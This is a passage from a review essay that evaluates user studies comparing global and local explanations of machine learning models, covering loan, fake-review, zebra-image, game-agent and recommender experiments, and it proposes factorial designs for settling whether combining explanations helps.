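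The word lists may have helped partly because they were short and easy to remember, so a list of the words with the highest average LIME scores might have worked well too, but nobody tested one. The fairest comparison is therefore between LIME and the surrogate highlights, which looked alike. Workers changed 7.7% of outputs after LIME and 21.3% after the surrogate highlights, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. The surrogate gives a word the same weight in every review, so workers could reuse what they learned. However, the advantage of the surrogate highlights over no explanation was only borderline in the researchers' main analysis.

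None of the explanations significantly improved workers' guesses of the model's output, and all the groups did only slightly better than a coin toss. Global word weights helped people control the model, though. Knowing that a few words push BERT toward "fake" is enough to suggest an edit, but predicting the output also requires weighing those words against everything else in the review.

The same was true of a simpler model whose word weights fully described how it worked. In the test, workers who had seen those weights lowered the model's confidence by 8.9 points, compared with 5.9 for workers who hadn't. But they guessed its output correctly only 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for the others. Like the eight-feature formula for apartment prices, the weights were exact but hard to add up.

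### Preferring an explanation and learning from it

People may also differ in how much they like global and local explanations of the same kind of model. Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, using decision trees that predicted whether patients would develop heart disease. A local explanation gave the one rule that applied to the patient. A global explanation listed every rule for high risk and then named the one that applied. Part of a global explanation might read: "A patient has high risk if they are a heavy smoker, or if their cholesterol is high even if they are not a heavy smoker."

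The team analyzed answers from 49 online participants, who each saw an easy and a hard example of both kinds. After reading an explanation, participants rated it and marked the features they thought mattered to the model. All the scores run from 0 to 1:

| | Local, easy | Local, hard | Global, easy | Global, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I understand how the model would behave for another patient" | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
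| "This explanation is too long" (paraphrased) | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Errors in marking features | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

People found the global explanations wordier than the local ones and made more errors with them, but felt just as able to predict what the model would do with another patient. The researchers sorted participants into three groups by how similar their ratings were. One group of 11 strongly preferred local explanations, another of 22 rated global explanations slightly higher, and a third of 16 strongly preferred global explanations but criticized the writing. Because the groups were based on the ratings themselves, they describe this sample and don't establish that there are three types of user.

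The errors are weaker evidence against global explanations than they appear. The correct answer for a local explanation was the features in the patient's own rule, while for a global one it was every feature in the tree. One example tree used HDL, a type of cholesterol, in a rule that didn't apply to the patient. A participant who left out HDL would have been right after a local explanation and wrong after a global one, even with the same understanding of the patient's result. The global explanations also had more features to find, and the two kinds of explanation described different trees.

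Most importantly, participants never had to predict the model's output for another patient. The study shows that people can feel ready to make such predictions without having demonstrated that they can, much as Chromik's participants overrated their understanding of loan decisions. It doesn't show whether reading all the rules would have helped.

### Judging one case or the whole model

Someone checking a model for unfairness may need to know whether it treats a group badly in general or treated one person badly. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, studied both problems with more than 160 online workers and a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Two of the four explanation styles were global and described how the model works. Of the two local styles, one listed changes to a defendant's details that would alter the prediction, and the other referred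 to similar past cases.

The researchers trained one version of the model on the original data, and in that version being African American raised the predicted risk. They trained another on data adjusted to reduce this bias, which lowered the weight on race from 0.177 to −0.036. Workers who judged the first version therefore saw a model with a general problem. The researchers also found 23 defendants whose prediction from that version would change if only their race were different, and made sure workers saw such cases.

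Dodge and colleagues expected local explanations to be better at exposing cases where a defendant's race changes the prediction. Someone who reads "Changing this person's race changes the prediction" knows immediately that race was decisive. A reader of a global explanation would know that race has a small weight, but would have to add up all the defendant's other features to see whether that weight was decisive. The researchers concluded that different styles of explanation may be better at exposing different fairness problems. Workers' reactions also depended on their existing views about algorithms and about the use of race.

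This supports using local explanations for complaints about single decisions. It is limited evidence about prediction, because the workers judged fairness and didn't forecast outputs. The statement about race also gave them the answer to a counterfactual question instead of leaving them to predict it. A defendant would want to know that answer, but it is little help in predicting how the model would treat anyone else.

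### From predicting the model to relying on it

People who can't predict a model may still use it well if an explanation helps them notice its mistakes. To examine this, Cau and Spano (2025) reanalyzed two of their own experiments in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*. In one, 146 people judged loan applications, and in the other, 96 people screened job candidates. Participants saw an AI's recommendation and confidence, along with either feature attributions or what the researchers call a "model-centric" explanation.

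When the AI was right, high confidence nearly tripled the odds that people decided correctly. Attributions multiplied those odds by 1.46 compared with model-centric explanations, and Cau and Spano estimate that this improved accuracy by about 6%. But deciding correctly in these cases means agreeing with the AI. Attributions could produce this result just by making people more likely to agree, which would lead to worse decisions when the AI was wrong.

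The researchers examined the AI's mistakes separately, but only those it made with low confidence. There the effect depended on people's need for cognition, a measure of how much they enjoy thinking hard:

| How often people copied an uncertain, wrong answer | Model-centric explanation | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Low need for cognition | 28% | 11% |
| High need for cognition | 17% | 24% |

Cau and Spano suggest that attributions gave less analytical people something concrete to check, while more analytical people used them to convince themselves of a bad answer. That is possible, but the analysis covers only 133 decisions and the result was barely significant (p = 0.041). The percentages are also hard to reconcile with the paper's regression, which implies that people with a low need for cognition copied about 81% of such mistakes in the hiring task when they had a model-centric explanation.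 This evidence is too weak to justify choosing explanations by personality.

The comparison also mixes global and local explanations, because the "model-centric" explanations in the loan task were anchors, which are local. Only the hiring task used descriptions of the whole model. The loan data came from the researchers' earlier paper, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), which compared six kinds of AI assistance with none. They reported that attributions did not significantly improve performance in that study.

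### Why the results disagree

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, argue that studies of global explanations disagree because they use different tasks. People working with tables of data can't easily see how, say, an applicant's details lead to a prediction, so it helps them to know how the model uses each feature. With text or images, they can often judge the material for themselves, so a global explanation only adds to their workload.

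The idea is sensible, but it is based on about two studies on each side, and the survey's overview lists one of the studies that found no benefit as using tables. The hotel reviews don't fit the pattern either, because they were text and global word weights still helped more than anything else. The benefit may instead depend on whether people can judge a case without help, and few people can recognize a fake review by reading it.

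Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, make a similar idea precise. They point out that an explanation is calculated from the input and the model's output. An ideal reasoner who already had both would gain nothing from it. Explanations can therefore help only by drawing attention to information that people have in front of them but don't use. The room for improvement is roughly:

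room = (best possible accuracy with all the facts) − (best possible accuracy using only people's unaided decisions)

If an ideal reasoner could get 85% of loan decisions right from the application forms, and 75% right from knowing only what the officers decided, an explanation could add at most 10 percentage points. If the reasoner could already get 84% right from the officers' decisions, an explanation could add at most one point.

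Guo and colleagues applied this to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, and their unaided decisions contained little useful information. Highlighted words raised their accuracy by 10 points, and similar examples raised it by 8. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive, which most readers can do easily. The explanations contained almost no information that people hadn't already used, and changed accuracy by −2 to +1 points.

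This explains well why explanations help in some tasks and not in others. But highlighting random words in the hotel reviews also raised accuracy, by 7 points, so much of the benefit can't have come from the information in the highlights. All the explanations were also local, and people were judging the reviews, not predicting what a model would do. In this framework, a global summary carries no information on its own about any particular applicant, because it is the same for all of them. It can still help if it changes how people interpret the facts, for instance by warning them that the model is unreliable and that they should trust what they know.

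Expertise may explain some of the disagreement. Ziadeh and Knoche report that experts in a field, such as doctors, care more about how a model works overall and less about explanations of single cases, because they can often judge those cases from the raw data. But only 12 of the 41 papers they reviewed tested the experts the system was meant for. Technical expertise doesn't seem to be enough, since Im and colleagues' participants knew machine learning and still gained no clear benefit.

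Low fidelity explains the poor results less convincingly. People still made mistakes or failed to predict the output even though the heart-disease explanations came directly from the trees and the word weights of the simpler hotel-review model were exact. A surrogate that disagreed with BERT on about one review in eight was also the most useful explanation in its experiment.

The choice of test cases probably matters more. Dodge and colleagues added cases near the model's decision boundary, and Hase and Bansal chose cases so that the model was wrong on half of them. Both had good reasons, but such choices can change which explanation does better. The loan rule list matches the model's decision for 40% of applicants in Ines's position and 90% of everyone else. If a researcher drew half the test cases from people like Ines, someone who applied the list perfectly would score 65% instead of 87.5%,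 and the list would look much less useful.

### A test that could settle the question

No study has yet compared global and local explanations of the same black box in a forward test that prevents leakage, uses ordinary cases, and includes a group that saw no explanations. *ConSim* (2025) offers a good starting point. Its participants, either people or language models, first see the global explanation, if there is one. They then study examples of the model's outputs, with or without local explanations, and finally predict new outputs without seeing either kind of explanation.

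For the loan model, four groups could spend the same amount of time on the same 30 past applicants:

| Group | What people study |
|---|---|
| Comparison | Applicants and the model's decisions |
| Attributions | The same, with an attribution for each applicant |
| Anchors | The same, with an anchor for each applicant |
| Rules | The same, with one rule list for the whole model |

Everyone would predict the model's decisions for new applicants from memory, then for a different set of new applicants with their study materials in front of them. The rules group would have its list, and the other groups would have their 30 applicants and any explanations of them. These materials would not give away the answers, because none of the explanations would be about the applicants in the test. In a counterfactual round, participants would predict how the model would respond to edits of the practice applicants.

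The main score should come from a random sample of applicants. Researchers could report a separate score for borderline cases, to show whether an explanation works in general or only on those cases. In a last round, people would decide whether to follow the model's recommendations, some of which would be confident and wrong. Repeating the experiment with fake reviews and with easy product reviews would test whether the benefit depends on what people can already judge for themselves. Including some working loan officers would test whether it depends on expertise.

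A study would need about 1,250 predictions per group in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 75% accuracy. That is 42 people making 30 predictions each, and perhaps twice as many people in practice. Hase and Bansal had about 180 to 320 predictions for each method and type of data, which helps explain why so few of their results were clear.

If the rules group did best with new applicants, and the attributions group did best with familiar applicants whose details had been changed, lenders would have reason to train officers with rules and to use attributions when applicants ask what they could change. If neither group beat the people who had seen only past decisions, lenders would do better to spend their money on showing officers more examples.

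## Whether giving both kinds together helps

Lenders could train loan officers with a rule list and then explain individual decisions as the model makes them. The argument for doing both is that people can learn what the model normally does from a summary, then use a local explanation to see how a particular case departs from it.

Suppose the model approves Omar, who earns $75,000, has debts of 25% of his income, has missed a payment and has been in his job for four years. His attribution is −30 for the missed payment, +14 for income, +10 for low debt and +2 for time in the job. These add up to −4, which lowers his score from the average of 62 to 58, still above the 50 he needs. An officer with only the rule list would have expected a refusal and wouldn't know why the model approved him. The attribution alone would show the officer that Omar's income and low debts made up for most of the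 missed payment, but not that the model refuses four out of five people who miss one. An officer given both can learn the rule and the reason Omar was an exception to it.

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) argue in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* that a local explanation can show what an agent pays attention to in one situation, but not how it acts in others. A global summary made up of scenes shows how the agent acts, but not what information it used.

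However, a second explanation takes time to read and may only repeat the first. In some studies that Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed, adding global explanations to local ones kept people from trusting the model too much, while in others it only gave them more work.

### Measuring the benefit of a combination

A proper test needs four groups of people. Call their accuracy *N* with neither kind of explanation, *G* with a global one, *L* with a local one and *B* with both. Two numbers then matter:

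gain over the better kind = *B* − (the larger of *G* and *L*)

interaction = *B* − *G* − *L* + *N*

Suppose accuracy is 60% with neither, 70% with only a summary and 65% with only local explanations. If the two benefits add up, people with both will score 75%, a gain of 5 points over the summary alone, and the interaction is zero. If they score 70%, the interaction is −5, and local explanations add nothing for people who already have the summary. If they score 82%, the interaction is +7, so each kind makes the other more useful, as the argument about exceptions predicts. A lender would care mostly about the gain over the summary alone, because any gain might justify the cost of adding local explanations.

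### Concept scores for a zebra classifier

The largest reported benefit comes from Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*. They used concept-based explanations, which describe a model with ideas that people recognize, such as stripes, instead of single pixels. Their starting point was an existing global method called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which works as follows:

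1. Collect pictures that show the concept and pictures that don't.
2. Run both sets through the neural network and record the activity in one of its layers.
3. Find the direction in that layer that best separates the two sets.
4. For each photograph of a zebra, check whether a small step in that direction raises or lowers the network's score for "zebra".
5. Report the share of photographs for which it raises the score.

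TCAV ignores how much the score changes, which can make an irrelevant concept look important. For a network that distinguished vertical bars from horizontal ones, TCAV rated the bars' color as significant in two of three layers, although color was irrelevant to the answer.

Schrouff and colleagues therefore measured the size of the effect by combining TCAV with integrated gradients, the local method that tracks a model's output on the way from a neutral input to the real one. In one version, the calculation is simple:

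concept score = (output for the photograph) − (output after removing some of the concept from the layer)

If the network is 90% sure that a photograph shows a zebra, and 50% sure once the stripes are removed, then stripes score 0.40. This is a local explanation. Averaging the score over many zebras gives a global explanation on the same scale, so people can compare a photograph with the average for its class. In a close-up of a zebra, stripes counted for more than average. In a photograph taken from farther away, they counted for less, and the animal's resemblance to a horse counted for more. The researchers hand-picked these photographs, but the examples show what a combined explanation could offer.

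In the user study, 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners looked at 40 photographs and predicted whether a network would label each one "zebra". Everyone got basic facts about the network, similar to a short model card. One group of 27 got nothing else, 28 people also saw the global concept scores, and 23 saw the global scores and the local scores for each photograph. The last three rows sort the photographs by whether the network's answer matched the label that at least 80% of participants chose:

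| Photographs | No explanation | Global | Global and local |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 69% | 65% | 82% |
| Network agreed with people | 66% | 66% | 84% |
| People disagreed among themselves | 65% | 58% | 72% |
| Network disagreed with people | 68% | 68% | 74% |

Adding local scores to the global ones raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, to 82%. But no group saw only the local scores, so the study can't show whether the global scores helped.

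The local scores also described the test photographs themselves, so they may have revealed the answers. For example, a photograph of a cross between a donkey and a zebra had a score of zero for every concept, and the network answered "not zebra". Anyone who noticed that a "zebra" answer needs some high scores could predict this without knowing what the concepts meant. People who saw local scores also agreed with each other much more about what the network would do, which could mean that they understood it better or that they all used the same clue.

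Participants showed some signs of real understanding. They described weighting the local scores by the global ones, so that a positive score for "animal" counted for more than a negative one for "color", which is how a combined explanation should work. The researchers point out that their test suited local explanations, since many of the photographs were borderline. But the improvement was smallest, and not significant, where the network disagreed with people, which is where users most need to know what it will do. Only 11 photographs fell into that group.

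*ConSim* tested similar explanations without the leak, using language models in place of people to predict the outputs of text classifiers. Explanations made no difference when the classes had their real names, apparently because the language model relied on its prior knowledge of the task. When the researchers replaced names such as "surgeon" with "Class_0", global explanations helped, but adding local ones did not seem to help further. This suggests that leakage may account for much of the 17-point gain. However, the simulated user was GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and people might learn more from the local scores than it did.

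### Saliency maps for a game-playing agent

Huber and colleagues came closer to the four groups that a proper test needs. They took policy summaries of three Pacman agents and added saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that mattered most to an action. To make the maps, they divided the network's score for the chosen action among the units that produced it, working back layer by layer until each pixel had a share. The pixels with the largest shares glowed green in the videos.

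Some of the 133 online participants saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV scenes, in which the agent's choice matters most, and others saw scenes the agent met often. Half of each group also saw the maps. No group saw only local explanations, because someone has to choose which moments to explain, and that choice already gives participants some information about the agent as a whole. The nearest equivalent is the group that saw maps on frequent scenes.

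Participants named the objects that mattered most to each agent, gaining points for right answers and losing them for wrong ones. They also described each agent's strategy and chose the better player from each pair of agents.

| | Frequent scenes | Frequent scenes with maps | HIGHLIGHTS | HIGHLIGHTS with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the better agent | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Score for naming objects | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.55 |

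Radensky, Downey and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*, cite this study as showing that people with both kinds of explanation did best. They did have the highest averages, but their margin over people with HIGHLIGHTS alone was one percentage point in one task and 0.05 points in the other. The two kinds of explanation seem to have overlapped, because when people chose between agents, adding the maps raised scores by 11 points for those who saw frequent scenes (p = 0.062) and by almost nothing for those who saw HIGHLIGHTS, an interaction of −10.

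With frequent scenes, the maps may even have made people worse at naming objects, since the score fell by half. The researchers tested only for improvements, so they don't report whether this drop was significant.

The written descriptions are more favorable to combining the two kinds. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS with maps scored 2.13 for describing the agents' strategies, compared with 1.50 for HIGHLIGHTS alone (p = 0.088). Those with maps more often noticed that the agents attended to the area right around Pacman, and those with HIGHLIGHTS more often worked out what the agents were trying to achieve. This is weak evidence that the two kinds convey different things, and nobody had to predict an agent's next move.

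Many participants made little use of the maps. They mentioned the green highlighting in fewer than a third of their reasons for naming objects. In pilot studies, some people took scattered attention as a sign of skill, when the agent hadn't yet learned what to look at. The maps also failed to distinguish between certain actions, which limits how well they can explain why the agent chose one of them. Participants who had studied AI did better with maps, but only 17 of them took part in that task.

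### Showing what an agent expects to gain

Septon and colleagues, a team that included Huber, suspected that the saliency maps were to blame and replaced them with reward decomposition. Reward decomposition trains an agent to split its estimate of future reward, *Q*(*s*, *a*), into a separate estimate for each type of reward *c*. The agent then acts on their sum:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = sum of *Q*ᶜ(*s*, *a*) over all types of reward *c*

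In an invented example, a driving agent earns rewards for speed, for changing lanes and for staying in the right-hand lane:

| Action | Speed | Changing lanes | Right-hand lane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up | 7 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Move right | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |

A bar chart of these numbers shows that the agent speeds up for the sake of speed, while a saliency map would show only which cars or lanes it was attending to.

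The researchers tested each way of choosing scenes with and without the bars, as Huber and colleagues had done with maps. After screening, 127 people judged four driving agents and 159 judged three Pacman agents. Participants said which of two goals each agent prioritized, or that it prioritized neither.

The reward decomposition bars helped in both Pacman and the simulated highway. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pacman, possibly because the highway allows few different ways to behave. Across all the agents, people who had the bars did about equally well whether they saw HIGHLIGHTS scenes or frequent ones, so the combination did not beat the bars alone.

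The researchers make an exception for agents whose priorities were close. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and one Pacman agent valued blue ghosts only slightly more than normal pellets. These are the shares of people who got those priorities right:

| Agent | Frequent scenes | HIGHLIGHTS | Frequent scenes with bars | HIGHLIGHTS with bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
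| Driving | 18% | 26% | 44% | 55% |
| Pacman | 12% | 30% | 20% | 31% |

For the driving agent, the combination scored 11 points higher than the bars on frequent scenes. Without the bars, HIGHLIGHTS added 8 points, so the two benefits roughly added up. But the 95% confidence intervals for the two best groups, 41–69% and 34–54%, overlap considerably. For Pacman, the combination scored only one point higher than HIGHLIGHTS alone. These are also only two of the seven agents, so the results are better treated as a reason for another experiment than as evidence that combining works.

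The test was also unusually favorable to the bars, because participants had to judge what the agent valued and the bars showed nearly that, much as an attribution can reveal an output. The researchers acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well. People who saw the bars got still images, while the others watched videos, so the groups differed in more than the explanation. The study does show that the quality of the local explanation matters, because the bars gave people usable information where the maps mostly hadn't.

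### Explaining a feed of research papers

Radensky and colleagues studied a system that recommends computer science papers. Its local explanation listed two to four terms that had led it to recommend a paper. Its global explanation listed the 80 terms that mattered most to the whole feed.

In the first study, 30 researchers spent up to 15 minutes adjusting a feed on a topic they had chosen. Half of them used the local and global explanations in turn, and half had both at once. People with both felt more able to explain how the system should change than people with only the global explanation (p = 0.015) or only the local ones (p = 0.030). Neither difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The question measured confidence, which can rise much more than accuracy, as it did when Hong and Roth's volunteers read GPT-4's explanations.

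People given both kinds opened 2.7 local explanations on average, while people given only local explanations opened 9.3. The layout may have been partly responsible, because it put both kinds in one sidebar. Still, a designer who adds a summary can't assume that people will read the local explanations as carefully as they did without it.

In the second study, another 30 researchers judged whether recommended papers were relevant to a feed. Then they ranked three papers in the order they thought the system would put them, which is a small simulation test. They also rated again how well they could explain what the system should change. There were no significant differences on any of these measures, so the study did not confirm the earlier benefit.

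On one of the two feeds, about misinformation on social media, people with both explanations were slower to spot irrelevant papers than people with either kind alone, and slower to do the ranking than people with only the global list. This delay is plausible, since they had more to read, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers hadn't planned the comparison, each group had only seven or eight people, and a follow-up with time limits found no clear advantage for any kind of explanation.

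Both studies may have been poorly suited to detecting a benefit. Researchers can usually judge a paper from its title, so they had little need for explanations. In the second study, they also had to work with topics they hadn't chosen.

### Two local explanations can also beat one

Even if two explanations help more than one, this may not be because one is global and the other local. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) combined two local kinds, saliency maps and reward bars. In the study, 124 students from outside computer science watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 points, the agent had to attack one of four targets. Students predicted its choice, then saw what it did, along with maps, bars, both or neither. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions.

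Only the students who saw both kinds gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). The two kinds helped students notice different things. All eight students who noticed that the agent was irrationally afraid of harming its own side had seen the bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it changed its behavior when it was about to die, 10 had seen the maps.

Students could presumably have learned both of these things from a summary or from a better local explanation. The benefit came from covering more of what the agent was doing. The same cause could explain any benefit in studies that compare one explanation with a global-and-local pair, because the pair always contains more information.

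Better descriptions did not reliably lead to better predictions. In their longer account of the experiment, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Anderson and colleagues report that students with both explanations were sometimes worse than every other group at predicting the agent's next action. These students also reported a disproportionately high mental workload. No group improved noticeably at prediction over the 14 rounds. Students predicted each action before they saw its explanation, so leakage can't have raised their scores, and the experiment is therefore better evidence about prediction than the zebra study.

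### What people ask for, and when

People often say they want both local and global explanations. According to Radensky and colleagues, *Gamut* (Hohman, Head and colleagues, 2019) found that data scientists used the two together to understand a model, although novices preferred local explanations and experts preferred global ones. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts want from explanations under European data protection law, most participants found local SHAP scores at least somewhat helpful for understanding a decision. Some found global SHAP scores completely unhelpful for that purpose, and some suggested combining the two. These are preferences, which have often been a poor guide to what helps people predict a model.

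A designer can offer both kinds without showing them at the same time. Spillner and colleagues argue that people who aren't AI experts usually ask about a particular output because it surprised them. In their example, a household robot puts a birthday cake on the patio. Its owner asks why, but already knows that the cake has to stay cool. The owner wants to know why the robot didn't use the fridge, and the useful answer is that the cake was too big.

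This suggests giving people a summary first, and a local explanation only when the model's output differs from what the summary predicts. The explanation could then focus on that difference. For Omar, the officer only needs to know that his income and low debts kept his score above 50 despite the missed payment, not the full list of scores. The loan rule list gives a different answer from the model for 125 of 1,000 applicants, so officers would have to read an explanation for about one application in eight.

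Huber and colleagues propose something similar for agents. They would start with a policy summary and let people ask what the agent was focusing on, with text to help them interpret the answer. In an early design study by Radensky and colleagues, most of the six participants also wanted to switch explanations on and off.

People who ask for explanations only when a decision surprises them won't question mistakes they expect. If the model refuses an applicant who has a missed payment but would have repaid the loan, the refusal matches the rule list and nobody asks about it. To catch such mistakes, a lender would need to add a behavior description that identifies groups with many wrong refusals, or explain a random sample of ordinary decisions. The approach also depends on an accurate summary, because people with a false idea of what the model normally does will be surprised by the wrong cases.

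There is better support for giving people general instruction before they start. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, concludes that a tutorial or introduction to the whole model can help people understand it more accurately. In *"Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?"*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) taught people to recognize fake reviews with tutorials made of general guidelines or selected examples with explanations. The tutorials improved people's performance both with and without live help from a model, so training and live help can work together. However, participants were judging reviews, not predicting the model's output. Some of the tutorials also used explained examples, so the study didn't cleanly compare global and local information.

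None of these experiments varied whether the global or the local explanation came first. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) split 20 people between two versions of a tool, one that presented three explanations in sequence and one that presented them together. But it was designed to measure usability and satisfaction, and with five novices and five experts using each version, it could have detected only very large differences.

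### A factorial experiment

A factorial experiment varies two things independently, so that every combination has its own group. For the loan model, comparing the first four groups below would show whether a rule list and attributions work better together than either does alone. The last two groups would show whether any second explanation would help just as much, a possibility that Anderson and colleagues' results raise.

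| Group | Global explanation | Local explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | None | None |
| Global | Rule list | None |
| Local | None | Attributions |
| Both | Rule list | Attributions |
| Two global kinds | Rule list and ranking of features | None |
| Two local kinds | None | Attributions and anchors |

As in a direct comparison of rules and attributions, everyone would study the same 30 past applicants for the same length of time, then predict the model's decisions for new applicants without seeing explanations for them. People given both kinds of explanation would have less time for each, so the results would account for the extra reading.

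In the group that gets both kinds, a third of the people could see the rule list first and a third could see the attributions first. The rest could study the list and then see attributions only for applicants whose outcome contradicts it. For 30 typical applicants, they would see about four attributions instead of 30. If they predicted as well as the others, most of the extra reading would be unnecessary.

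The new applicants should be a random sample, plus an extra set of people like Ines that the researchers score separately. If the argument for combining is right, most of the benefit will appear in the extra set, because someone who follows the rule list perfectly will be right about only 40% of those applicants. If predictions improved equally for ordinary applicants, that would suggest people had simply benefited from more information.

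The experiment would have to be large. Suppose accuracy is 70% with neither kind and 75% with either one. If the benefits add up, people with both will score 80%, and about 1,100 predictions per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point difference between having both and having one. If the two kinds reinforce each other and raise accuracy to 85%, detecting the interaction would take about 2,240 predictions per group, or 75 people making 30 predictions each. Huber and colleagues had about 33 people per group, and each compared three pairs of agents, for roughly 100 judgments per group.
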